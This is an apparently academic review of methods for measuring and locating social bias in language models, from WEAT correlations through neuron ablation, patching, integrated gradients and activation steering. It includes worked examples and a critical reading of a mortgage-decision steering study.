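
Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this with hundreds of trained models. They made word embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors afterwards. They built systems on the embeddings and compared WEAT scores with gaps in the systems' precision and recall. One system resolved pronouns in English, for instance by deciding whether "she" refers to the nurse or the farmer. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish.

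No relationship held across all the conditions. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with gaps in pronoun resolution for word2vec embeddings and no correlation for fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, its correlation with recall gaps was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had removed sentences. WEAT did not correlate positively with gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection in any condition.

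Part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the task data. The correlations became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Even where the correlation was strong, a WEAT score of zero corresponded to an F1 gap of about 0.1 on pronouns, so the internal measure would have missed a real difference.

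In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) correlated scores across 19 transformer models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Only one of their three intrinsic measures, a WEAT-like test called CEAT, uses internal vectors; the other two use word probabilities. For gender, CEAT had a correlation of 0.21 with the toxicity of the models' text. When the researchers replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones, the correlation rose to 0.91.

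That jump is the most striking of twelve comparisons, and it rests on about a dozen models because the researchers left the others out of the writing tests. For race, the same change left the correlation at 0.41. Matching the concepts can help, but Cao and colleagues still found no dependable link. Intrinsic measures also do not agree well with each other. Delobelle and colleagues report in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) that results can conflict when researchers change the sentence templates or the embeddings.

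The best results for an internal measure come from Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained versions of RoBERTa on ordinary data and on data altered to reduce bias. They then measured compression, which reflects how efficiently a probe can learn gender from the activations, and compared it with gaps in the models' outputs when resolving pronouns and predicting a person's occupation from a biography.

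For pronouns, compression accounted for 78 to 84 percent of the variation in seven of the ten output measures. For occupations, it accounted for at most 35 percent in any of the nine measures, and less than 7 percent in five of them. The pronoun result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the models fell into two groups. Those trained on extra sentences with the genders swapped had both lower compression and smaller gaps than the others, so any measure that cleanly separated the two groups would have correlated strongly with the gaps.

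Their retraining experiment is more informative. The researchers trained the model on a version of the occupation data with equal numbers of women and men in every profession. This reduced the correlation between the model's gender gap in each profession and the share of women in it from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression hardly changed. When they then froze the inner layers and retrained only the final layer on the original data, the correlation rose to 0.70. Some rebound was likely because the original data was biased. But training on the balanced data had evidently left gender information easily available to the final layer, which would matter to anyone who reused the model for another task.

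Even this measure depends heavily on the text used to compute it. After retraining, compression computed on the biographies accounted for 56.7 percent of the variation in one output measure. When Orgad and Belinkov recomputed compression for the same task on sentences from the pronoun test, the figure fell to 2.5 percent. An auditor who wants to use a probe as a warning should therefore run it on text from the model's intended use.

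None of this rules out a causal connection in a particular model, but testing for one requires intervening on the model. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, also changed the model's bias on later tasks.

### FairGap: internal and output shifts in recommenders

Recent work on large language models also finds a weak link. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built the FairGap benchmark for *Fair on the Surface?*, in which six open-weight models recommend films, books or games. The prompts come in matched pairs that list the same things a user liked and differ only in one sentence about the user, such as "The user is a woman."

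The output shift measures how much the two top-ten lists differ, with more weight on the highest places. The printed formula would give identical lists a shift of 0.35, but some reported averages are as low as 0.07, so the researchers presumably rescaled it. The internal shift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for the two prompts. Lu and colleagues compute it at four depths in the model, giving more weight to those where a probe predicts the attribute well. They then calculate the rank correlation between the two shifts across users.

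Averaged over the six models, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the attribute and the type of item. The size of the change in activations therefore predicted poorly which users would see different recommendations. But when the researchers tried three choices of activations with Llama-8B on films, the result depended on the choice.

| Activations compared | Correlation for gender | Correlation for race |
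|---|---|---|
| Average over the words that name the group | −0.244 | −0.104 |
| Last token of the prompt (the default) | 0.064 | 0.289 |
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.181 | 0.166 |

A measure whose sign depends on this choice cannot be used to determine how closely internal and output bias are related. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the alignment as a property of the measurement method rather than of the model.

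The researchers also describe "silent internal bias", where a user's recommendations barely change but the activations shift substantially. For gender and film recommendations in Llama-8B, 23.4 percent of users fell into this group when both measures were split at the median, compared with the 25 percent expected if the measures were unrelated. With the cutoffs at the top quarter, the figure was 18.4 percent, against an expected 18.75. A near-zero correlation would produce a group of this size, so the size is not separate evidence of hidden unfairness. Nor is a difference in activations surprising, since activations should differ between "woman" and "man" in any model that processes the sentence.

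FairGap has no neutral comparison, such as a sentence about the user's favourite colour, so it is unclear how much of the output shift comes from gender and how much from any change of wording. When Lu and colleagues erased the mean-difference direction for gender, the internal shift fell in all three cases they measured, but this did not mean fairer treatment. The output shift rose, in one case from 0.359 to 0.764. The model may have relied on gender information elsewhere, or the erasure may have disrupted its recommendations in general.

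### Strong associations and equal decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a similar gap without looking at activations. The study asked eight recent models to divide 100 points among possible levels of school or university prestige for people with various Chilean surnames. Seven gave significantly more points to the high-status levels for surnames associated with the elite than for common ones. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid whose profiles differed only in the name.

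Five models treated the two sets of surnames as equal to within a tenth of a standard deviation, a margin the study set in advance. Gemini 3.6 Flash was one of them, although it had given elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision gap was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but Gemini's results alone show that a model can strongly associate a name with status without using that association in its decisions.

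### Measuring bias without test sets

In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, by contrast, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal concepts can replace output tests, which take a lot of work to write. Their method, BiasLens, can in principle check any concept for which someone can generate example sentences.

To represent "doctor", the researchers have GPT-4o write sentences about doctors and train a probe at every layer to tell them from random web text. They then run the model on a neutral prompt and push its activations along the probes' directions until each probe is 99.9 percent confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder converts the final activations before and after the push into features, and the difference between the two, after normalisation, becomes the vector for "doctor". They do the same for "male" and "female" and calculate

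bias = |cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|

If the similarities were 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.10. Because of the absolute value, the score gives the size of an association but not which group it favours.

Gao and colleagues report strong agreement with established measures, citing rank correlations above 0.85. Only four of the twelve correlations with output measures in their results table exceed that figure, and they give one of those four as 0.60 in the text. Another is −0.94. Each correlation is based on just six data points. These are topics in customer and film reviews, such as food and service, which the researchers compared with positive and negative sentiment, so none of the twelve correlations concerns a demographic group.

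BiasLens compares its scores for gender and occupation with two other measures, which also don't test a model's decisions. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.79 with a sentence version of WEAT, and 0.15 to 0.49 with a measure based on the probability of sentences. BiasLens also gave Gemma 2 2B a score of 0.117 for the link between pain and gender, the highest of the five contrasts tested for pain. An auditor could use that result to help choose which matched patient records to test.

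## Locating bias in neurons, attention heads and connections

Localization is the search for the components that matter most for a biased answer. Researchers alter a component, run the model again and compare the outputs. The methods differ mainly in what researchers substitute for a component's normal activation and in how much computation the search takes.

### Ablation and patching

In ablation, the researcher switches a component off by setting its activation to zero or to an average. In patching, the replacement comes from another prompt. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* covers both with one formula. If F is the output of interest, such as the logit of Yes minus the logit of No, o is the component's activation and õ is its replacement,

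effect = F(with o replaced by õ) − F(with o unchanged)

Suppose a hiring model reads the same résumé under two names. The Yes logit exceeds the No logit by 0.5 for Emily and by 0.2 for Lakisha. A researcher reruns Lakisha's prompt with one attention head's activation copied from Emily's, and Lakisha's margin rises to 0.4. That head accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 difference between the names. If the researcher instead sets the head to zero in both prompts, the margins might fall to −1.1 for Emily and −1.2 for Lakisha. The difference between the names would shrink to 0.1, but the model would reject both applicants, because the head also does something unrelated to names.

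Setting a component's output to zero may give it a value it never takes in normal use, so later layers receive input unlike anything in training. Replacing the output with its average keeps the component's typical contribution and removes only what varies between inputs. Patching, which swaps in the output from a second prompt, is narrower because only the differences between the two prompts can have an effect. All of these tests can miss a component that has a backup. If two heads both copy the applicant's name, switching off one of them may change nothing.

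### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied a method from medical statistics to gender bias in language models. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

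For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured bias as

y = P(he) / P(she)

In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y is about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 percent and y is about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

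Two more runs separate what passes through a chosen component from what goes around it:

direct effect = y("man" in the prompt, component as for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse" in the prompt, component as for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

A neuron's indirect effect is the proportional change in y that results from patching that neuron. If patching raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5.

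Vig and colleagues found that patching about 4 percent of the neurons in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all of them. They use "neuron" for any single number in a layer's output vector, not just for units in the MLP. They tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". Patching ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. In a copy of the model with random weights, the effects were much smaller and weren't concentrated in this way, so the pattern comes from training.

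The neurons' separate indirect effects add up to 4.0, but patching them all together has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other. Some of the difference may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If ten neurons each multiply the bias ratio y by 1.5, their separate effects of 0.5 add up to 5, but their combined effect is about 57. Either way, ranking neurons one at a time can badly underestimate the combined effect of a group.

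A bigger problem is that "man" is male by definition. A component that makes "he" likely after "man" reflects ordinary English usage and would score highly even in a model with no stereotype about nurses. The neuron experiment therefore finds components that carry gender, which may not be the ones that carry the stereotype. The attention experiment tests for bias more directly, because grammar does not determine whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer. But its main results leave out sentences with negative or very small total effects, and including them lowers the average total effect from 0.249 to 0.115. In BERT, an older masked model, the effects looked concentrated under one method of scoring the answers and spread out under another.

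### Integrated gap gradients

Patching needs a separate run for each component, which is slow in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradients are faster because a single backward pass through the network computes them for every neuron. Each gradient is the rate at which an output would change if that neuron's activation rose slightly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, used gradients to search for "social bias neurons" in BERT and RoBERTa. Their method, integrated gap gradients or IG², starts from the gap between the probabilities of two groups:

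gap = |P(group 1) − P(group 2)|

They raise a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, w, and add up the gradient of the gap along the way:

IG² = w × ∫₀¹ (gradient of the gap at activation αw) dα

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IG² ≈ w × (1/m) × Σ (gradient of the gap at activation kw/m), for k = 1 to m

Take a neuron with an activation of 2, and suppose the gap between the stereotyped answer and the other one is 0.1a² when the activation is a. The gradient is then 0.2a. Four steps give these values:

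| Step | Activation | Gradient of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The average gradient is 0.25, so the score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The exact change in the gap is 0.1 × 2² − 0.1 × 0² = 0.4.

The score estimates how much the neuron adds to the gap. An exact score of 0.4 means setting the neuron to zero would shrink the gap by 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A negative score would mean the neuron narrows the gap, so removing it would worsen the bias. The four-step estimate is too high because the gradient keeps rising and each step uses the gradient's value at the end of that step. Using more, smaller steps reduces this error. Liu and colleagues use 20 steps, which would give 0.42 here.

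For a single neuron, the exact score therefore equals the effect of zeroing it, and 20 gradients take more compute than one ablation. Scaling many neurons up together saves compute because the same passes give all their gradients. The scores then add up to the total change in the output, but one neuron's score may no longer match the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

To find the neurons, Liu and colleagues wrote 193,800 prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is" followed by a blank. They tested the neurons in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text altered to counter stereotypes. For negative adjectives, zeroing the selected neurons cut the gap between "female" and "male" by 23 percent, and doubling their activations widened it by 29 percent. The same changes to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons had very little effect.

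Zeroing the neurons also lowered RoBERTa's stereotype score on StereoSet, which the researchers had not used in the search. The score fell from 62.46 to 57.43, closer to the ideal of 50, while the language-modelling score fell only from 91.70 to 91.39. A cruder method, zeroing every neuron that contributed to predicting either group, brought the stereotype score even closer to the ideal, at 53.82, but cut the language-modelling score to 30.61, which is worse than guessing.

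IG² linked few neurons in BERT to bias, on average about 1 for gender and 15 for ethnicity. Different wordings of the same comparison mostly led to the same neurons, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of accuracy. But a different pair of groups, or a different type of adjective, led to almost entirely different neurons. Someone who removes the neurons behind one stereotype should therefore not expect to have removed others.

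### Connections between components

Researchers can also look for the connections, or edges, along which one component's output reaches a later component. A model has far more edges than components, so patching them one by one is slower still. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching. If e is the activation passing along an edge,

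estimated effect = (e on the altered prompt − e on the original prompt) · gradient of the output at the original e

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate every edge. Researchers keep the edges with the largest estimates and call the small remaining network a circuit.

The shortcut assumes that the gradient is constant between the two activations. In the example above, suppose the altered prompt changes the activation from 2 to 0. The gradient at 2 is 0.4, so the estimated change in the gap is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8, twice the true change of −0.4.

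Syed and colleagues found errors of about this size in practice. In a small model that completes documentation for computer code, the shortcut made edges look roughly twice as important as patching did, and its estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the patching results. Its ranking of edges was still useful. On two of three tasks, it was better than a slower search based on patching at recovering circuits that people had already worked out.

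Researchers can reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as IG² does between zero and the actual activation. Or they can use the shortcut only to draw up a shortlist, which they then check with path patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes path patching as changing one path through the model and leaving the rest of the network untouched.

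### Checks on a localization result

Some components will always rank highest, even if the bias is spread evenly through the network. Researchers therefore need to compare the components they selected with the same number of randomly chosen ones, preferably from the same layers. If the random components change the bias score just as much, the search has not located the bias.

They also need to test general ability, including skills that the search did not try to protect, because a damaged model can look less biased.

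Finally, the effect has to appear on data that researchers did not use in the search or to tune a threshold. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, a few will fit any particular set of prompts by chance. New wordings of the same templates are a weak test. A separate benchmark is better. Gamboa and colleagues, for example, searched with CrowS-Pairs and checked on BBQ.

### Gender neurons and general neurons

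Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, show that a search for biased neurons can easily pick up neurons that do much more than carry bias. They traced how Llama-7B completes "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". Among possible next words, the model ranks "woman" 15th and "man" 109th for the nurse prompt, and "man" 4th and "woman" 189th for the guard prompt.

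Yu and Ananiadou found some neurons that respond to the stereotyped word, which they call gender neurons. In Llama models, a neuron's activation can be negative, which reverses its effect on the output. One neuron in layer 20 promotes words such as "herself" and "mother" when its activation is positive and words such as "himself" and "father" when it is negative. Its activation is 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. Their earlier work, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), describes a neuron that promotes names of professions. Its activation is 3.39 for "A woman works as a" and 0.14 for "A man works as a".

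Other neurons scored highly for a different reason. These "general neurons" sit in the first layers and respond to the marker that opens every text. When Yu and Ananiadou set two of them to zero, accuracy fell from 63.5 to 31.5 percent in reading comprehension and from 51.9 to 7.5 percent in arithmetic, and the model began answering "3+5=" with 1. Both neurons ranked in the top ten for gender bias across 1,000 test sentences, so searching with more sentences would not have screened them out.

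Yu and Ananiadou therefore excluded neurons that act on the opening marker. They shortlisted 150 others, switched them off one at a time to see how bias and arithmetic performance changed, and kept 50. They compared the results with those from their own earlier selection method and from fine-tuning (further training) on sentences with the stereotypes reversed.

| Llama-7B | StereoSet combined score (higher is better) | WinoGender gap (lower is better) | Reading comprehension | Arithmetic |
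|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| 50 neurons, new selection | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons, earlier selection | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The earlier selection has the best StereoSet score in the table, but it leaves the model barely able to add. StereoSet's combined score includes a language-modelling test, which evidently did not detect this damage. The problem is even clearer in a related model, Vicuna-7B, where zeroing the neurons with the largest activations cut the WinoGender gap from 1.16 to 0.13 but also reduced reading comprehension from 66.0 to 29.5 percent.

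The new selection did little harm, but it also removed less bias than fine-tuning. The search had used arithmetic but neither of the bias benchmarks, so the unchanged reading score is the better evidence that the model kept its abilities. Yu and Ananiadou compared their neurons with those chosen by other selection methods, not with random ones. This comparison supports their claim to choose neurons better, but it does not show how much of the modest drop in bias depends on these particular 50.

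### Fairness Pruning: neurons that moved bias both ways

In *Fairness Pruning* (July 2026), Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López looked for a method light enough to run on a consumer graphics card. They wrote 70 pairs of prompts in English and 100 in Spanish, covering age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. One pair was "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". Both prompts in a pair had to have the same number of tokens so that their activations lined up.

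For each neuron, they averaged the activation over all the tokens in a prompt and took the difference between the two prompts, ignoring its sign. The score is the mean of these differences over all the pairs in a category:

BiasScore = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ |average activation on prompt 1 − average activation on prompt 2|

They calculated the scores for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model trained heavily on Spanish. In all 30 combinations of model, language and category, the average score was highest in the final layer. This may be partly because the score does not adjust for layers with generally larger activations.

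A high BiasScore means only that a neuron responds differently to the two words. IG² measures whether a neuron widens or narrows the gap between two answers, but BiasScore does not use the answers. Suppose two neurons respond equally strongly to "Muslim". One raises the logit of a stereotyped answer by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.2, for a net increase of 0.1. Zeroing the first neuron leaves a decrease of 0.2, while zeroing the second leaves an increase of 0.3. BiasScore gives both neurons the same score, so it does not show which one to remove.

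Martra and colleagues zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ. These are the bias scores for religion in English, in percent, where positive values follow the stereotype:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Informative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
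| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on ambiguous questions and increased it on informative ones, while zeroing 40 increased it on both. In the larger model, zeroing 20 neurons nearly eliminated the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on informative ones.

The text the models wrote was just as unpredictable. When five neurons selected for race were switched off, the smaller model changed a police officer's words to a Black man from "I'm going to shoot you" to "I'm going to have to search you". But with the same neurons off, it also wrote that a Latino family's neighbours "started to hate them", although its original answer contained no such hostility.

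Martra and colleagues conclude that the neurons regulate how the model expresses bias rather than storing stereotypes, partly because zeroing the top-scoring neuron for religion changed almost nothing. But the result would be equally well explained if the neuron encodes religion and has little influence on the answers, which may be the case. Martra and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Voria and colleagues, who selected neurons in BERT that push towards a stereotyped answer and found that zeroing them consistently made that answer less likely.

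The experiments also have no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. BBQ has only 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so the drop from 5.33 to 3.67 is a net change of ten answers. Neurons selected for another category are a rough substitute for that control, and zeroing them also changed the religion score. On a Spanish version of BBQ, Salamandra's original score for religion on ambiguous questions was −9.72. Zeroing five neurons selected for *age* took it to −14.81, and zeroing 20 took it to −7.87. Shifts of a few points are therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role in religious bias.

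There is better evidence that small edits can leave most of a model's general abilities intact. Forty neurons are about 0.03 percent of those in the 1B model. Across four interventions on that model, each zeroing 5 or 20 neurons, it kept on average 99.49 percent of its original performance on five tests. The researchers did not run these tests on the most dramatic intervention, which zeroed 20 religion neurons in the 3B model, although zeroing 20 neurons selected for race in the same model did little harm. To control the direction of the change, Martra and colleagues propose a signed score based on pairs of prompts where the researcher knows in advance which prompt produces the biased response and which the neutral one.

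### Single attention heads in CLIP

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, March 2026) includes the random control that Fairness Pruning lacks. The researchers had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, choose among 42 professions for each of 25,416 photographs of people. CLIP labelled 78.2 percent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 percent of male doctors.

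CLIP places images and texts in the same vector space, so the researchers could compare each head's output with the vectors for phrases such as "Female person" and "Physician". They looked for heads that responded to one demographic group in particular and picked out four of the 384. They then replaced each head's output with its average over all the photographs.

Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted profession is unrelated to gender and 1 when the link is as strong as possible. Its average over the professions with significant gender gaps fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.30 to 64.72 percent. In ten repeats with four random heads from the same layers, V stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

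The overall change was small, but one head in the final layer had a large effect on how the model labelled doctors. Averaging that head alone raised the share of female doctors the model labelled correctly from 13.4 to 26.3 percent and barely changed the share for male doctors. That head accounted for 87 percent of the reduction in V for the profession.

Removing all four heads also cut accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points. The model's association of women with nursing had led it to mislabel female doctors, but had probably also helped it recognise female nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to repair it.

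The researchers ran the search and the test on the same photographs. They tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one that lowered V the most without reducing accuracy, so accuracy held steady partly because they selected for it. The random heads were not tuned this way. The fall in V is more than nine times the standard deviation among the random sets, so tuning is unlikely to explain all of it, but its exact size needs to be confirmed on new images.

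The same search failed for age. Averaging three selected heads barely lowered V for age, from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3 percent of young guards but 44.8 percent of older ones, and the intervention did not improve recognition of the older group. Age bias may be more spread out in CLIP, or comparing heads with phrases such as "Elderly" may be a poor way to find it. The test set has only 29 photographs of older guards, too few to tell which explanation is right.

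## Steering experiments on models whose outputs look fair

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, whereas ablation and patching remove or replace part of the model. In May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England steered a model that showed no racial gap in mortgage decisions, and got it to reject nearly all the applicants with White-associated names it had approved. They conclude that the model keeps a racial bias which it normally suppresses. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, mainly because their strongest push was 40 times the average difference that the names made.

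### How steering works

The usual steering vector is a mean difference computed from matched pairs. If h is the residual-stream activation at some layer, and μ is the mean difference (Black-associated names minus White-associated ones), then

steered h = h + d·α·μ

The sign d is +1 to push the activation towards the Black-associated average and −1 to push it towards the White-associated one. The multiplier α sets the strength of the push. The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered activation.

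In the earlier résumé example, the mean difference between women's and men's names was (2, −1), and the second résumé had the activation (2, 4) with a man's name. Adding the vector once gives (4, 3), the activation for the same résumé with a woman's name. Adding it 40 times gives (82, −36). All the numbers in the example's six activations are between 1 and 5, so this is far from anything a résumé would produce.

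A multiplier of 1 represents the average effect of changing the name. To judge how strong the steering is, researchers also compare the length of the added vector with that of the activation. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, multipliers of 60 in one model and 2 in another had similar effects because the added vectors were the same size relative to the activations.

### A mortgage audit with no racial gap

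Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. Each application listed a credit score, income, loan amount, loan as a share of the property's value, and US county. The names came from lists of 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names. The researchers told Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer model from Google, to act as a mortgage underwriter and answer A to approve or B to deny. They blocked all other tokens and recorded the decision and its margin, the logit of A minus the logit of B.

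Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. It treated the two versions differently in only 22 pairs, approving only the version with the White-associated name in 12 and only the version with the Black-associated name in 10 (p = 0.83). The margins were also nearly the same. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model was not answering at random.

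These counts give a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The estimate is precise, but it covers only one bare prompt. A gap might appear once the prompt includes the realistic detail of a bank's own system, as one did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

### Does the model amplify race and then suppress it?

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of every prompt and computed μ at each layer. The length of μ grew from close to 0 at the start of the network to about 1,200 in the penultimate layer, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. They interpreted this as the model amplifying racial information and then suppressing it just before answering, as a fail-safe.

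Tripathy and Buckmann report that μ, the difference between the names, grew from layer 24 to a peak at layer 46. But the activations in the residual stream also grow as each layer adds to them, and μ was about 1 percent of their size at both layers.

The drop from 1,200 to 8 in the last layer could also come from a change of scale. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. The researchers ran Gemma with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which for models of this kind normally returns the last layer's activations after that rescaling. Their cosine similarities, which ignore length, fit this explanation. For the paired applications, cosine similarity stayed close to 1 through most of the network but dipped in the last layer, which means the two versions were slightly further apart in direction there. A fail-safe should have brought them closer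 together.

### The four steering conditions

For the steering tests, Tripathy and Buckmann drew 100 pairs at random. Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names. They steered at every second layer, with multipliers from 5 to 40, and counted how many decisions flipped.

Steering the model's activations for the 32 approved White-associated applications towards the Black-associated average had little effect in the early and late layers. In layers 18 to 24, a multiplier of 40 changed almost all of the approvals to denials. The sample is large enough to show that the flip rate was high, but all 32 applications came from one prompt template and the same short lists of names.

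The researchers call the bias asymmetric because the reverse interventions had much less effect. Their design assumes that a model that treats race symmetrically should show similar flip rates for the two approved groups, and similar rates for the two denied groups. But even a perfectly symmetric effect would not produce these matching rates. Suppose a push towards the Black-associated average lowers the margin by 2, and a push the other way raises it by 2. An approved applicant with a margin of 1 would drop to −1 under the first push and be denied, but would rise to 3 under the second and stay approved.

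The table compares the reported results with what two simple explanations predict.

| Applications | Number | Push towards | If the two pushes have equal and opposite effects | If any large push causes denial | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated, approved | 32 | Black | Flip | Flip | Almost all flip |
| Black-associated, approved | 31 | White | No flip | Flip | Unclear |
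| White-associated, denied | 68 | Black | No flip | No flip | No significant flips |
| Black-associated, denied | 69 | White | Flip if close to approval | No flip | Far fewer flips |

The second row is the most useful for distinguishing the explanations, but the written results are unclear about it. Tripathy and Buckmann describe two panels of a figure as showing Black-associated denials, and one of these presumably shows the missing test on approvals. In their introduction, they write that steering was markedly less effective when they reversed both the group and the direction. If that refers to the second row, it is evidence against the idea that any large push causes denial, but equal and opposite effects would also produce this result.

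In their discussion, the researchers base their claim of asymmetry on the first and last rows. That comparison is more sensible, but the two groups may have started at different distances from the threshold. The applications included credit scores as low as 300, so some of the denied applicants may have been far from approval. An applicant with a margin of −4 is still denied after steering raises it by 2. Equal and opposite effects on the margin could therefore produce every result in the table. The average change in margin in each condition would be a better test, but the researchers report steering results as flip rates.

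The answer letters are another possible confound. In the printed prompt, A always means approve and B always means deny, so steering that favoured the letter B for a reason unrelated to race would look like a racial effect. This is plausible because the version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved every application, and Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that it simply preferred the letter A, which is more common in text. Swapping the letters and repeating the steering would show whether the letters explain the effect.

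### What so large a push can show

Since μ is about 1 percent of the activation's size, a multiplier of 40 adds a vector about 40 percent as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, adding this vector turns the activation by about 22 degrees, whereas the average difference between the names turns it by about half a degree.

The experiment used steering multipliers of 5 or more, so it never tested a difference of normal size. The original audit, which found no gap, did in effect test one, because changing the name shifts the activations by about one μ on average.

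A difference that has no visible effect on decisions at its normal size may reverse them at 40 times that size because it always had a tiny effect. If a multiplier of 40 lowers the margin by 2, and the effect is proportional, then changing the name lowers it by 0.05. That would change decisions only for applicants within 0.05 of the threshold. This explanation does not require the model to be suppressing the name's influence.

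The effect may also appear only when the push is large. Like zeroing a component, such a push gives later layers unfamiliar input, and their response may be unrelated to how they normally process names. Tripathy and Buckmann favour a third explanation, in which later parts of the network have learned to ignore or cancel the racial signal and the push overcomes this.

All three accounts predict the same flips at α = 40. Measuring the margin at many multipliers between 0 and 5 would show whether the effect is proportional. To test for suppression, a researcher could try to find the components responsible and disable them while leaving the racial difference at its normal size. If a gap then appeared between matched applications, that would be good evidence that the model had been suppressing a bias.

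Other researchers have kept their pushes closer to normal activations. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that judges hazards in images, and sets α = 1 to the observed difference in activations between frightening and neutral scenes. It rejects a scale that would have made the push about seven times larger, because that would take activations far outside the training distribution and produce degenerate text. The rejected push would have been as long as the whole activation. That is larger than the push in the mortgage experiment relative to the length of the activation, but much smaller as a multiple of a difference the model actually encounters.

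*Rule vs.Consequence* directly checks whether steered activations stay within their usual range. With a push about 14 percent as long as the activation, 94.2 percent of the individual numbers in the steered activations stayed within three standard deviations of their usual averages, compared with about 99.7 percent on a bell curve. The check is loose, because a combination of ordinary numbers can still be very unusual, but Tripathy and Buckmann report no such check. They also do not report whether the steered Gemma still approved people with good credit more often than people with bad credit. If it denied everyone, we could learn little about race from the flips. Whether a steered model still works normally clearly depends on the steering strength. In 2024, Anthropic found a range of strengths for steering with SAE features that left a model's abilities largely intact.

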